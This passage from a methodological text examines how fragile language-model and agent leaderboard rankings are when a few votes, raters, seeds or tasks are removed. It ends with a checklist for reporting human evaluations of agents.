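Another way to test a ranking is to find out how many judgements must be removed to change it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a fast method that estimates how much each judgement affects the gap between two models in a Bradley–Terry ranking, removes the most influential ones and fits the ranking again. The second fit confirms any change of leader, but the method may miss a smaller set of judgements whose removal would also change the leader.

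| Data | Votes removed to change the leader | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes was enough to reverse the order of two preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of the GPT-4 versions lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. Such surprising losses have a large effect on a Bradley–Terry score.

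These are worst cases, in which the method chooses which votes to remove. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials on Chatbot Arena and in every trial on the other datasets.

A small percentage can sound more alarming than it should. Suppose A leads B by $z$ standard errors after $n$ decisive comparisons. Its lead in wins is then $z\sqrt{n}$, and removing that many of its wins produces a tie. As a share of all comparisons, this is

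$$\frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n}=\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The percentage of comparisons that must be removed to erase a lead depends on the sample size, so it can't be compared between a large leaderboard and a small study. A lead of five standard errors is very strong evidence that A is better, yet with 100,000 comparisons, removing 1.6% of them would erase it. With only 100 comparisons, it would take removing 20% to erase a barely significant lead of two standard errors. The two GPT-4 versions, whose order depended on two votes out of 57,477, were practically tied, which a confidence interval for their difference would also have shown.

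Rankings that account for confidence intervals were harder to change in most cases. On WebDev Arena, this method ranked one model clearly first, and ending its sole lead required removing 160 votes (1.5%).

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. The questions may well have helped, but expert judges can't explain why a version of MT-bench with a language model as the judge was also fairly stable, with 1.7% of votes having to be removed to change which model ranked first. MT-bench also compared only six models, and its top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, were probably further apart than two versions of GPT-4.

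#### Removing raters, seeds and tasks

The percentages from chatbot leaderboards don't apply to studies of agents, which usually have far fewer judgements. But the method works for many agent rankings, because they use the same Bradley–Terry model. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, the method doesn't assume that the votes are independent.

Removing whole raters, seeds or tasks is more informative for an agent study, because these would change in a repeat. The organisers of BASALT 2022 could fit the ranking 65 times, leaving out a different rater each time, and then do the same with seeds. If the winner changes when one rater is left out, the result depends on that person's taste. The 2021 ranking fails the same test for tasks, because KAIROS loses first place when the waterfall task is left out.

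A ranking can pass this test and still be unreliable. If all the raters come from a group with unusual preferences, leaving out any one of them would make little difference. The test is also hard to interpret with three raters, because each removal takes away a third of the data.

### A reporting checklist

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks researchers to justify their sample size and state which differences they could detect, and to explain how they handled early stopping, multiple comparisons and dependent data. Mei and colleagues show that the basic facts about a human evaluation fit in one paragraph. For a ranking of agents, a paper should report:

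- the number of distinct episodes, seeds and raters, and the share of answers from the busiest rater;
- how the team recruited, trained and screened the raters;
- the wins, draws and losses for each pair of agents, and how many answers the team discarded and why;
- the difference between the agents that matter most, with an interval that allows for repeated raters and episodes;
- the smallest difference the study could detect with 80% power, next to the observed win rate, as Lee recommends;
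- every agent version, task and question the team tested, including those missing from the main results;
- which scoring and stopping rules the team fixed before it saw any results;
- whether the order changes without any one rater, seed or task;
- where to find the individual judgements, with anonymous rater identifiers.
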